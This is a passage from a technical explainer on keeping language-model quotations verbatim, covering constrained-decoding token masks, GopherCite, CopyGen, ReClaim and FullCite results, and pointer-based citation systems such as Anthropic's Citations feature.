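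Training data contains false statements, so even a continuous match is not evidence that a statement is true. Liu describes an OLMo model that gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in examples used in a later stage of training. The match helped explain the error, and Ai2 removed such dates from a larger model's training data.

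Web pages copy each other, so several matching documents are not independent confirmation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the training data. Matching documents may also be about something else. GPT-4o judged only 55% of the top five documents relevant to the question and answer. The researchers warn users not to treat the documents as supporting evidence or citations, or as the cause of the model's answer.

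A missing match doesn't show that a statement is false or new, because a paraphrase won't match its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed variables in longer snippets, the remaining matches were short strings that many programs share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

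## Restricting generation to words in the source

Constrained decoding prevents misquotations by blocking every token that would make a quotation differ from the source text, whereas a string search can only reject a misquotation after the model has written it.

### The token mask

At each step the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵥ is the score of token *v*, its probability is

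*p*ᵥ = e^(*z*ᵥ) / Σᵤ e^(*z*ᵤ),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general algorithm for restricting the choice. Before each step, software tests every token to see whether adding it would still satisfy the rule. The result is a mask, a list with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for each forbidden one. The software then sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero, usually by changing their scores to −∞. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of each becomes

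*p*′ᵥ = e^(*z*ᵥ) / Σ_(*u* in *A*) e^(*z*ᵤ).

Suppose a model is quoting the invented document and has written "pain in". With made-up probabilities, the mask has this effect:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| humans | 40% | 0% |
| patients | 30% | 60% |
| mice | 12% | 24% |
| every | 6% | 12% |
| End of quotation | 2% | 4% |
| All others | 10% | 0% |

"Humans" was the most likely word, but "pain in humans" does not occur in the document, so the mask blocks it. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, so "patients" is still five times as likely as "every". The mask doesn't make the model better at judging which passage to quote. If only one token is allowed, the software will pick it even if the model gave it a probability of one in a million.

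### Which tokens are allowed

Inside a quotation, the model can generate only a token that follows the quoted text so far somewhere in the source, or the token that ends the quotation. To find the allowed tokens, the software keeps track of all the positions in the source where the quotation could continue.

Let the source text be the tokens *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁. Before the quotation starts, the set *P* contains every position from 0 to *n* − 1. Each time the model writes a token *q*, the software replaces *P* with

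{ *p* + 1 : *p* is in *P* and *x*ₚ = *q* }.

It keeps the positions where the source has the token the model just wrote, then moves each one forward by one. The model's next token must be one of the tokens at these new positions.

The table shows two quotations from the invented document. Each word counts as one token, punctuation doesn't count, and word numbers start at 0. After the first word, the model may also end the quotation.

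| Quotation so far | Positions of the next word | Allowed next words |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 to 40 | Every word in the document |
| pain | 9, 20, 33 | in |
| pain in | 10, 21, 34 | mice, patients, every |
| pain in patients | 22 | over |
| reduced | 8 | pain |
| reduced pain | 9 | in |
| reduced pain in | 10 | mice |

"Pain in" and "reduced pain in" end with the same two words but allow different continuations, because the positions depend on the whole quotation so far. A decoder that checked only the last two words would allow "every" after "The drug reduced pain in". The model could then write the false sentence from the previous section, "The drug reduced pain in every patient".

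The opposite mistake is to follow only the first occurrence. After "pain", the decoder would keep position 9 and drop positions 20 and 33, so a model that was about to quote "pain in patients over 60" could write only "pain in mice".

*ChopChop* (2025) gives the standard names for two properties of constrained decoding. A decoder is sound if every output obeys the rule, and complete if it can produce every output that obeys the rule. Checking only the last few words makes a decoder unsound, but searching the source for the finished quotation would expose the error. Dropping positions makes a decoder incomplete, which is harder to notice because every quotation still passes the search.

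Incomplete constraints, which wrongly exclude some valid outputs, can make a model much less accurate. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) tested such constraints on code. The share of outputs that exactly matched the reference solution fell from 48.1% to 28.6% for Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and by 97% for Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, but barely changed for a third model. The figures for quotations may differ.

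Some systems use matches with the source without forbidding any tokens. CopyGen, which Zhang and colleagues present in *When Copying Is Hard*, finds the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the source and looks up which tokens follow it there. A small trained component then raises or lowers those tokens' scores. This can make copying more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee verbatim quotations, because the model can still depart from the source's wording mid-quotation.

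### GopherCite's syntax and states

A decoder has to know when the model is quoting, since the rest of the answer should be free text. GopherCite, which pioneered constrained quotation, used a fixed template:

`%<claim>%(document title)%[quotation]%`

The model writes the claim first and then chooses a quotation to fit it. This order also lets a developer supply the claim and have the model add only the title and quotation.

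Menick and colleagues describe a decoder with seven states. It moves from one to the next when the model writes the template's punctuation.

| State | What the model may write |
|---|---|
| 1. Start | Anything |
| 2. Inside the claim | Anything |
| 3. Claim ended | Only the start of a document title |
| 4. Inside the title | Only the exact title of a document in the input |
| 5. Title ended | Only the start of a quotation |
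| 6. Inside the quotation | A token that begins a new quotation, continues the current one or ends it |
| 7. Quotation ended | Anything, including another claim |

The sixth state, at least as the paper words it, has a gap because a token can begin "a new quote" if it exists anywhere in the documents. If this exception applies throughout the quotation, the matching positions no longer restrict anything, and the decoder guarantees only that each token occurs somewhere in the source. The model could then write "The drug did reduce pain in patients over 60", which uses only words from the invented document but reverses its finding.

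Menick and colleagues may have meant the exception to cover only the first token. Elsewhere they describe the mask as blocking tokens that do not occur in the documents "as a contiguous subsequence". But some of the examples in their prompts joined separate passages with an ellipsis, which a strict rule would forbid. A developer who copies the design should require a new pair of markers for each passage.

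The rule also allows quotations from any document in the input, not just the one whose title the model has written, so a quotation could come from one document and carry the title of another. This couldn't happen when GopherCite answered questions, because it was given one document at a time, but it was given up to five during training. Limiting each quotation's possible starting positions to the named document prevents the error.

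Without the mask, the fine-tuned model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on new examples. Before fine-tuning, putting a few examples in the prompt was enough to get the model to pick decent evidence but not to copy it exactly, especially when the quotation was long, so Menick and colleagues also used the mask when generating answers for the training set.

The mask did not make other checks unnecessary. In a later stage of training, software scored the model's answers and reinforced the better ones. It subtracted a penalty from an answer's score if

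- the answer did not follow the template, or the quotation contained the template's own punctuation;
- the title did not belong to any document in the input;
- the quotation did not match the source, ignoring capital letters;
- the claim or the quotation was empty;
- the quotation was shorter than a minimum length, set at 5.

Menick and colleagues say they needed the penalty because their constrained decoder was an unfinished prototype. A finished one could enforce almost all of these rules itself. For example, it could withhold the token that ends the quotation until the quotation is long enough. Running a string search on the result is still sensible, because it takes little compute and would reveal a bug in the decoder.

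The best current models gain less from a mask than GopherCite did, because they made almost no copying errors in the clinical-guideline test. With such a model, it may be simpler to search the source for each finished quotation and ask the model again if the search fails. A failed search is also a useful warning that the source may contain no suitable evidence, which a mask would remove. A mask is more useful with small models, which make more copying errors.

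### Token boundaries

A token may be only part of a word, and many tokens include the space before a word, so software can split the same text in several ways. The word "pain" may be one token at the start of a quotation and a different token after a space in the middle of a sentence. A decoder that compared token numbers would treat these as different words and block a correct quotation.

The solution is to compare characters and allow a token only if its characters continue an occurrence of the quotation so far. After "The dose was", the invented document continues with a space and "1.5 mg". Once it has written the space, the decoder can allow a token for "1", "1." or "1.5", if the vocabulary has one, but must block "15". *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) sketches a proof that masking can ensure the decoded text always obeys the rule while still allowing any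 sequence of tokens that spells a permitted text.

Letting a model choose how to split text into tokens has a drawback, because models learn mostly from text split in one standard way. When the rule leaves only one possible continuation, LLGuidance, a constrained-decoding library developed at Microsoft Research, inserts that text in the standard split. According to a comment in its source code, letting the model choose the split in such cases generally reduces both quality and speed.

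Comparing characters also lets a quotation begin or end inside a word or number, as "5 mg" does in "1.5 mg". The decoder therefore needs the same rule about word and number boundaries as a string search.

The end of a quotation can cause trouble too. Many vocabularies have a single token for a full stop followed by a quotation mark. If that mark closes the quotation, the decoder must check the two characters separately, or it will block a token the model would normally use there. The source may also contain the closing marker. In JSON, a common format for structured data, every quotation mark inside a piece of text needs a backslash before it, so the decoder has to copy from a version of the source with the backslashes added, and the software has to remove them before showing the quotation.

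### What the mask costs

A vocabulary typically has between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, and testing each one at every step could slow generation down. Libraries avoid most of these tests by arranging the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. If no permitted continuation starts with "q", the library skips every token that does.

According to LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, the library computes a mask in about 50 microseconds on average in a test with complex JSON formats. The CPU can do this while the GPU calculates the model's scores. The mask adds almost no delay if it is ready before the scores, which in practice means within 0.1 to 10 milliseconds. Masks that allow only a few tokens are quick to compute, so quotations should be an easy case after the first few words.

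Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three constrained-decoding tools on questions about Turkish legal documents. The tools' times per answer differed by less than 2%. The paper did not report the time without constraints, so its results don't show whether constraints slow generation.

For a single document, software can work out the sets of matching positions in advance by building a suffix automaton, a network of states that accepts exactly the continuous strings of a text. Each state stands for a different set of positions where a string can end. dsa-templates' *Suffix Automaton*, a programming reference, puts the maximum at 2*n* − 1 states for a text of length *n*, so the 41 words of the invented document need at most 81. During generation, the decoder only has to store its current state.

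For a large collection, the decoder can use an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array. The decoder stores only the two ends of the block of matching suffixes, and each new token narrows the block. The time needed to list the possible next tokens does not depend on the size of the collection. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2022) used this method to find passages in Wikipedia. In the paper's example, a model that has written "carbon" can continue only with "tax", "dioxide" or "atom".

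Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, aimed to extend GopherCite's approach to a collection of a billion tokens. Their system, RICHES, writes a few words of free text about what it needs to find, copies a statement from the collection, and repeats these steps until it can answer. It works on several candidate texts at once so that it can recover if one goes wrong.

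The statements that RICHES copies can differ in wording from the original source. One of its indexes contains short, self-contained statements that another language model derived from Wikipedia. In such an index, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" becomes "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter". The mask guarantees that the output matches the index, but a reader who searched Wikipedia for the sentence might not find it.

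When the source is a collection of documents, the decoder also has to control which document each quotation comes from. *1-PAGER* (2023) has a model write a series of keywords to find a document, and allows each new keyword only if it occurs in a document that matches all the earlier ones. The same rule could keep several quotations within one document.

### What current software offers

A mask has to change the scores before the software picks a token. Developers who run a model on their own machines can usually do this, but most companies that offer models over the internet do not let customers set masks.

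citeformer, a Python library that stops models from citing sources they were not given, shows what is possible. It applies its mask directly in three programs for running local models, and one hosted service accepts its rules unchanged. For six other services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it uses "structured outputs", a feature that forces the output to follow a schema (a description of the required format). citeformer restricts only the citation markers, so the model can still misquote a source that it cites correctly.

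Output can follow a required format and still have the wrong content. In the tests by Uğur and colleagues, the tools made models write document references in the required form, but between 0.06% and 3.2% of the references were wrong. A schema can also restrict content by listing the permitted values of a field. For a short document, a developer could list every sentence and require the model to choose one, as long as the list stays within the provider's size limits.

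Two libraries for local models have a built-in rule for copying a continuous passage. LLGuidance has one, and XGrammar's *Lark Grammar* documents a compatible version. The developer cuts the source text into chunks, and the rule accepts any run of consecutive chunks. The size of the chunks determines what the model can quote:

| Chunk | What a quotation can be | Result for the invented document |
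|---|---|---|
| Character | Any continuous string | Allows "5 mg" |
| Word, cut at white space | Whole words, with any attached punctuation | Blocks "5 mg" but allows "the drug relieved pain in every patient;" |
| Sentence | One or more whole sentences in a row | Blocks both |

Sentences are the safest of the three. To quote the press release, the model would have to copy the whole sentence, including the part where the company withdraws its statement. This would not help if the withdrawal were in the next sentence. Whole sentences can also make generation faster. In the invented document, only one sentence starts with "The drug", so once the model has written those two words, LLGuidance can fill in the rest by itself.

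The built-in rule also accepts an empty quotation, so the developer needs a separate check for that. LLGuidance limits the size and complexity of its rules by default, so it is worth testing the longest document the system will handle.

XGrammar can combine free text with constrained passages. The model writes freely until it produces an opening tag chosen by the developer. It must then follow the rule for that passage and write the closing tag, after which it can write freely again.

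### Exactly what the decoder guarantees

With a correct decoder, the text between the opening and closing markers occurs as one continuous string in the stored source text of the named document. This holds for any model, however bad it is at copying, provided that the decoder

- tracks the whole quotation and not just its last few tokens;
- starts a new quotation only after a new opening marker;
- considers only positions in the named document;
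- compares the decoded characters;
- passes the quotation to the reader unchanged.

If the answer reaches its length limit in the middle of a quotation, the words written so far are still verbatim. But the quotation may stop just before an important qualification, so the software should discard it or mark it as incomplete.

The guarantee does not cover the choice of passage. A model can still start or stop a quotation in the wrong place, and GopherCite sometimes picked genuine passages that were misleading.

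The restriction also does not cover text outside the markers. GopherCite's second state, inside the claim, allows any token, so the model could write that the report found "complete relief in all patients", with ordinary quotation marks around invented words. Blocking quotation marks in free text would prevent this, but it would also block quoted titles and scare quotes, and single quotation marks are hard to tell from apostrophes. Scanning the finished answer for unmarked quotations is less drastic, and systems that rely on string searches have to do this too.

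## Choosing the right span when copying is forced

A mask stops a model from quoting words that are not in the source, but the model still chooses which passage to quote, where to start and when to stop. Suppose the model should quote this sentence from the invented document: "In the human trial it did not reduce pain in patients over 60." The model can go wrong in at least five ways, and a mask prevents only one.

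| Error | What the model quotes | Does a mask prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word inside the span | "In the human trial it did reduce pain" | Yes |
| Late start | "reduce pain in patients over 60" | No |
| Early stop | "In the human trial it did not reduce pain" | No |
| Running past the end | "… patients over 60. An early press release said the drug relieved pain" | No |
| Wrong passage | "The drug reduced pain in mice." | No |

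The late start reverses the finding, and the early stop turns a result about one age group into a result about everyone.

Models that copy perfectly can still choose spans badly. In the clinical-guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims. According to a support checker, however, the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partially supported most of the rest. When the researchers searched for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. For nearly half of its claims, the model had read adequate evidence but quoted the wrong part or too little.

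### How early words can commit a model to the wrong passage

A mask can even push a model away from the right passage. Yeginbergen and colleagues give an example from a report about schools. What looks like a heading, "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments", is followed directly by a student's remark about teachers. A few lines later, a sentence begins "Inclusive and culturally responsible learning environments affirm". The model copied that sentence but wrote "responsive" instead of "responsible".

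A mask that follows the matching positions would allow "responsive", because the heading contains it. After "environments", however, the model could only stop or continue into the student's remark. Choosing one wrong word from the source would have prevented the model from copying the intended sentence.

*RetroLLM* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in Wikipedia and called it false pruning. The decoder used beam search, which keeps several candidate quotations at once and drops the least probable ones after each token. The right passage often dropped out early because its first few words were less probable than those of other passages. The text's relevance to the question fell most sharply within the first 13 tokens.

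Their remedy has three steps:

1. The model writes a few key phrases, and software uses them to pick out a small set of documents.
2. A separate model scores the passages around those phrases for relevance to the question.
3. During quotation, the decoder adds a bonus to every allowed token that leads towards a high-scoring passage.

An allowed token *v* with score *zᵥ* gets a new score of *zᵥ* + λ*S*, where *S* is the relevance of the best passage the token could lead to and λ sets the size of the bonus. The table gives the share of questions a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly, averaged over three question sets.

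| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain mask over all of Wikipedia | 27.2% |
| No mask, so the model writes its evidence from memory | 41.6% |
| Full method without the relevance bonus | 44.3% |
| Full method | 66.0% |

The plain mask did worse than no mask. False pruning should be much rarer in a single report, because there are fewer wrong continuations to choose from. A developer can reduce it further by ranking the sentences first and letting the mask accept only the top few, but if the ranking leaves out the right sentence, the model can't quote it.

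### How often models miscopy

A mask is worth its risks only if the model would otherwise miscopy. Measured rates of miscopying vary widely, partly because the tests use different tasks.

In the clinical test, where models were told to copy word for word, 11 of the 14 attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models, and the lowest, GPT-4.1 mini, did so for 36.3%.

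In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions and support their claims with excerpts from research articles. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, and each answer contained about 31. The share of valid excerpts ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. Only exact matches counted as valid, so some of the failures may be just formatting differences.

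The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the model. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, the prompt called for parents' concerns in their own words but didn't explicitly require exact quotations. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted verbatim 95.0% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 94.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so less than half the time. In the clinical test, however, GPT-5.4 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.3% of its claims. The two tests also differ in language and subject, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, explicitly asking for an exact copy is easy, so it is the first thing to try.

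### CopyGen: learning when to stop

Long passages are harder. CopyGen comes from a different team, the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *When Copying Is Hard*. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- **Contracts:** extract several clauses and return them in JSON.
- **Literature:** quote a passage, such as a description of a procedure, from a scientific article.
- **Code:** explain a block of Python briefly, then reproduce it.
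- **Random sequences:** copy a long string that resembles a cryptographic key.

An answer counts as correct only if all of it matches the reference, apart from blank lines and some white space. The instructions largely determine where to start, because they give the clause's heading, the passage's opening words or the block's first line. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can keep copying accurately and stop in the right place, but hardly tests whether it can choose good evidence.

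The two main errors are drifting to a wrong token inside the span and running past its end. In one case of drift, a model copied "IPv" as "Ipv" in the middle of a random key. A model can also stop too early. When asked for a whole laboratory procedure, one model quoted only the first sentence.

They found that these errors occur where the model is nearly undecided. If *s* is the next token in the source and *zᵥ* is the model's score for token *v*, the source margin is

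Δ = *zₛ* − max_(*v* ≠ *s*) *zᵥ*,

the score of the source's next token minus the score of its strongest rival. The margin is usually large and positive inside a correctly copied span. At a drift, it is slightly below zero, so the rival wins. At an overrun, it is slightly above zero, so the model carries on copying when it should stop.

CopyGen leaves the model itself unchanged and adds three small trained components:

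1. **Trigger.** Software finds the longest run of recent output tokens that also occurs in the source. If the run has at least five tokens, the first component decides whether to start copying or let the model continue as usual.
2. **Length proposal.** The second component predicts how many more source tokens to copy.
3. **Verification.** The model scores each proposed token in turn. The third component adds a correction *b*, between −8 and 8, to each source margin. The software outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one for which Δ + *b* is not above zero.

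The proposals are deliberately long. For one model on the literature task, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted length was 140. If the software accepts none of the proposed tokens, the model writes a single token using similarly corrected scores, and the cycle starts again.

These made-up scores show how the correction can repair both kinds of error:

| Quotation so far | Next source word | Strongest rival | Δ | *b* | Result |
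|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the human trial it did" | "not" (14.0) | "reduce" (14.3) | −0.3 | +1.0 | Copies "not" |
| "… in patients over 60." | "An" (12.2) | End of quotation (12.0) | +0.2 | −0.9 | Stops |

Adding 1 to every margin would fix the drift but make the overrun worse. In a test with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised average accuracy on the three realistic tasks from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the trained correction raised it to 72.9%.

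The main comparison averaged three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Ordinary decoding | Rule-based mask | CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Literature | 62.3% | 62.5% | 86.4% |
| Code | 76.9% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
| Random sequences | 54.5% | 54.5% | 88.4% |
| Average | 51.9% | 51.6% | 70.3% |

CopyGen was also about 15 times as fast as ordinary decoding on average, because it can output many tokens at once.

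The mask's 0% on contracts is probably due to a fault in that particular mask. The clauses had to sit inside JSON strings, where a line break is written as a backslash followed by the letter n. A mask built from the raw source text would block those two characters. The result for random sequences is harder to explain, since a mask should prevent wrong characters. Either few of the failures involved wrong characters, or this mask didn't block them.

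On code, the mask and a crude rule that always copies the longest matching continuation both beat CopyGen. The rule scored 92.9% on code but 0% on contracts and random sequences.

Larger models fail on contracts too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 99.2% of the random sequences right but only 56.0% of the contracts. One wrong character in any clause fails the whole answer, so the share of clauses it miscopied could be well below 44%. For example, if each answer had four clauses and the model copied each clause correctly 86.5% of the time, independently, 56% of its answers would pass.

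Much of the difficulty with contracts also seems to come from the required format. Fine-tuning on 658 examples, which adjusts a model's weights, raised the three small models' scores on this task from 6–19% to 90–99%. Across all four tasks, fine-tuning alone reached 91.3%, and adding CopyGen raised this to 95.2%.

The benchmark's reference answers may contain errors. In the paper's literature example, the source excerpt includes the citation marker "[33]", but the reference answer omits it. If the model received the text as printed, an exact copy would count as wrong.

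CopyGen's training does not always transfer to new kinds of document. When trained only on literature and code, CopyGen left Qwen3-8B's score on contracts at 16.3%, the same as without CopyGen. Training on contracts raised the score to 34.8%. CopyGen also does not help choose a passage, because its trigger can act only after the model has copied five tokens.

### ReClaim: the quotation first, then the claim

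ReClaim, which Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Ground Every Sentence*, reverses GopherCite's order of claim and quotation. It alternates between two fine-tuned models:

1. The reference model reads the question, the retrieved passages and everything written so far. It then copies one or more whole sentences from the passages.
2. The claim model reads only the quotations and claims written so far, including the new quotation, and writes the next claim.
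3. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

The mask for the reference model is a prefix tree, in which sentences that begin with the same tokens share a path. The model has to start at the beginning of a sentence and copy it to the end. It can then add another sentence, or generation can pass to the claim model. The model can still choose the wrong sentence.

With this mask, all of the quoted text matched the passages. With three examples in the prompt and no mask or fine-tuning, 72% to 78% of it matched.

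Hiding the passages from the claim model made a large difference. Xia and colleagues also trained a single model, using the same kind of mask, to write both parts with the passages in view. A support checker found 68% to 70% of its claims fully supported, compared with 90% to 92% for the two-model version. Both systems' scores are probably too high, because the researchers had used the same checker to filter their training data.

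The separation has drawbacks. The two-model version covered slightly fewer of the expected points than the single model on two of the three question sets. Writing out the quotations also more than doubles the length of the output. And the claim model cannot detect that a quotation is misleading in context, because it does not receive the surrounding text, such as a following sentence that withdraws the quoted one.

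### FullCite: prompting, constraining or repairing

FullCite, the system by Yeginbergen and colleagues, follows each claim with a document identifier and a quotation. The researchers compared three ways of producing them:

- **Prompting** asks the model for verbatim quotations and checks nothing.
- **Constrained decoding** enforces the format and the source's wording. If an attempt fails, the model starts again at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, up to three times.
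- **Later alignment** lets the model write freely and then replaces near-matches with the source's own words, as described earlier, searching only the named document.

They tested two small open models on ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ExpertQA (questions from 32 fields). The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the quotations matched the evidence marked as correct. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini marked this evidence and the researchers reviewed it.

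| Model and question set | Prompting | Constrained | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Alignment beat constrained decoding in all six rows, though in two of them by roughly a point or less. For Gemma on BioASQ, plain prompting beat both.

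The constrained decoder may not be a fair test of masks in general. According to the paper, it would have rejected the word "responsive" in the example about schools and started the answer again. A mask never needs to reject a word after the model has written it. After the last failed attempt, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. This happened for 56.6% of ASQA questions with constrained decoding, 41.7% with alignment and 0.2% with prompting. The high ASQA scores may partly reflect which questions the systems declined to answer.

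Simpler methods sometimes scored higher than every version of FullCite. One baseline had Gemma write an answer without quotations and then searched the documents for matching sentences. It beat FullCite on ASQA with 75.1, but scored only 16.8 on BioASQ. ReClaim's method with Qwen beat FullCite on BioASQ with 44.0 and on ExpertQA with 33.6. However, the FullCite paper describes ReClaim as writing the claim before the quotation, while Xia and colleagues describe the reverse, so it is unclear which order the comparison tested.

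The researchers also measured how similar each quotation was in meaning to its claim, and better evidence did not always score higher. For Qwen, similarity on BioASQ fell from 64.9 with prompting to 53.5 with constrained decoding and 56.8 with alignment, and it also fell on the other two question sets. For Gemma, it rose on ASQA and BioASQ and barely changed on ExpertQA. A fall is not necessarily bad, because a model that invents or alters a quotation can word it to match the claim.

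Neither constrained decoding nor alignment corrected the model's bias towards citing the first documents in the prompt. On BioASQ, where the model received five documents, 81.8% of citations went to the first two with prompting, 83.9% with constrained decoding and 82.3% with alignment. If the model had cited all five equally, the first two would have received 40%. Shuffling the documents and asking again is an easy way to test a system for this bias.

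GPT-5.4 rated, from 1 to 5, how well the quotations supported their claims. All three methods received high average ratings, and alignment received the highest. Two of the researchers rated 50 aligned examples by hand, and most of their disagreements, with each other and with GPT-5.4, were between the two lowest scores. The sample was small, and the raters had designed the system.

### Which method to use

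A good first step is to ask the model for exact quotations and search the source for a few hundred of them. If almost all match, the developer can use the string search with a retry and focus on improving which passages the model picks. Otherwise, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the developer can control decoding and how exact the end of each quotation must be.

| Situation | Method | Precaution |
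|---|---|---|
| The developer controls decoding, and whole sentences make acceptable quotations | Mask that allows only whole sentences from the named document | Rank the sentences first if the source is large |
| The developer controls decoding, passages are long and must end at an exact point, and several hundred examples of the same kind are available | Fine-tuning, then a trained copier such as CopyGen if errors remain | Search the source for every finished quotation, because training guarantees nothing |
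| The developer cannot control decoding, and most failed quotations are near-matches | Later alignment to a whole sentence in the named document | Show the source's own words, and judge support again after the replacement |

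## Letting software insert the quotation from a pointer

A model can output a pointer to a sentence, such as its number, and ordinary code can then fetch the sentence. The model can't misquote the sentence because it never has to write it. This method doesn't require control over decoding, so it also works with models that a developer can only use through an API.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the source text into units, such as sentences, and give each unit a unique label.
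2. Store a table that links each label to the unit's text, document and position.
3. Give the model the labelled text and ask it to put a label after every claim.
4. Look up each label in the table. If it isn't there, the model invented it, and the software rejects the citation.
5. Insert the stored text next to the claim, in a style that sets it apart from the model's own words.

The invented document has four sentences:

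| Label | Characters | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 to 20 | The dose was 1.5 mg. |
| S2 | 21 to 51 | The drug reduced pain in mice. |
| S3 | 52 to 114 | In the human trial it did not reduce pain in patients over 60. |
| S4 | 115 to 220 | An early press release said the drug relieved pain in every patient; the company withdrew that statement. |

If the model writes "The drug did not help older patients" and adds the label S3, the software inserts the third sentence of the source. The model can only cite whole sentences, so it can't cut a word like "not" from the quotation.

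Splitting the text needs care, because software that cut it at every full stop would turn "The dose was 1.5 mg." into "The dose was 1." and "5 mg." A pointer to the second piece would then produce a verbatim quotation with the wrong dose.

Labels also work better than asking the model for character positions. Guan (2026) warns in *Attributable by Construction* that models miscount positions and invent spans. Copying a label that appears right next to the sentence is much easier for them.

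### Deterministic quoting

Yeung described this method in *Deterministic Quoting*, published in April 2024. Yeung works at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, and wanted quotations that medical staff could trust without checking the wording. The software inserted whole paragraphs and showed them on a blue background. Yeung argued that the only way to be sure a language model hasn't changed a text is to get it to the reader without passing it through the model.

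In a test with 60 questions, Yeung compared a standard GPT-4 system with a version that used deterministic quoting:

| | Standard system | With deterministic quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statements outside the quotations | 12% | 2% |
| Relevant quotation or data | 90% | 92% |
| Question answered | 83% | 88% |

The test had so few questions that 12% is about seven answers, 2% is one, and the difference in relevance is a single question. It suggests that pointers don't make answers worse, but it is too small to show an improvement.

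When a model returns a pointer, it can point to the wrong passage. If it writes S2 instead of S3, the lookup still succeeds, and the reader gets a real sentence from the source, but the wrong one. A miscopied word is easier to catch, because a string search will usually fail and the software can warn the reader. Yeung's first version prompted the model to write out the whole paragraph along with its label, then discarded the model's copy. A developer could compare that copy with the stored paragraph before discarding it, since a large difference would suggest a wrong label. Asking for only the unit's first few words would require less output.

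Labels must also be unique across the collection. Yeung used headings as labels where possible, because they mean something to a reader. But several documents may have a "Section 1: Introduction", and a collection may contain several revisions of the same document. Adding a document and version number to each label prevents these duplicates.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI provide

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has offered pointers as a built-in feature since January 2025. As Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, the feature takes over the difficult parts of building a system like Yeung's. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations*, the company's software splits each document into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. The model outputs its citations in an internal format, which software then converts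 into the cited text and a location. The type of location depends on the document:

| Document | Smallest unit | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Sentence | Character range, counted from 0 |
| PDF | Sentence | Page range, counted from 1 |
| Custom content | Any block the developer supplies | Block range, counted from 0 |

Every range stops just before its end number. A PDF citation with start page 1 and end page 2 therefore refers to page 1 alone, and an interface that prints "pages 1–2" would be wrong. In Anthropic's plain-text example, the cited text includes the space after the full stop. If the sentence about mice were cited the same way, it would run from 21 to 52 instead of 51.

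For a PDF, the developer still has to find the sentence on the page to highlight it, and text extraction errors can make this harder. In one of Anthropic's published examples, "self-improvement" comes out as "selfimprovement" because the PDF split the word at the end of a line. The feature can't cite images, or scans that contain no extractable text. A developer can run text recognition on a scan first and submit the result as plain text, but the quotation will then repeat any recognition errors.

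The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers only the citations the model makes, and the model may leave a claim uncited. In Anthropic's example, a customer asks for a tracking number. The answer cites two sentences from the shop's help pages but gives no citation for its conclusion that the order probably hasn't shipped yet.

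Missing citations matter most when a developer uses the model to fill in a table. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "dose: 1.5 mg", and checking that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the feature guarantees neither. Prompts that ask for only JSON may produce few or no citations. A valid citation can also accompany a wrong value; for example, the model could write "dose: 15 mg" and cite S1. Software can detect this error in values that should be copied unchanged by searching the cited sentence for the value as a complete number.

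There is little published evidence that the feature improves citations. Anthropic (2025) reported that, in internal tests, the feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom-built systems. Its customer Endex, a financial software company, said invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%. A lookup should eliminate invented sources, but neither figure measures how often the cited sentences support the claims.

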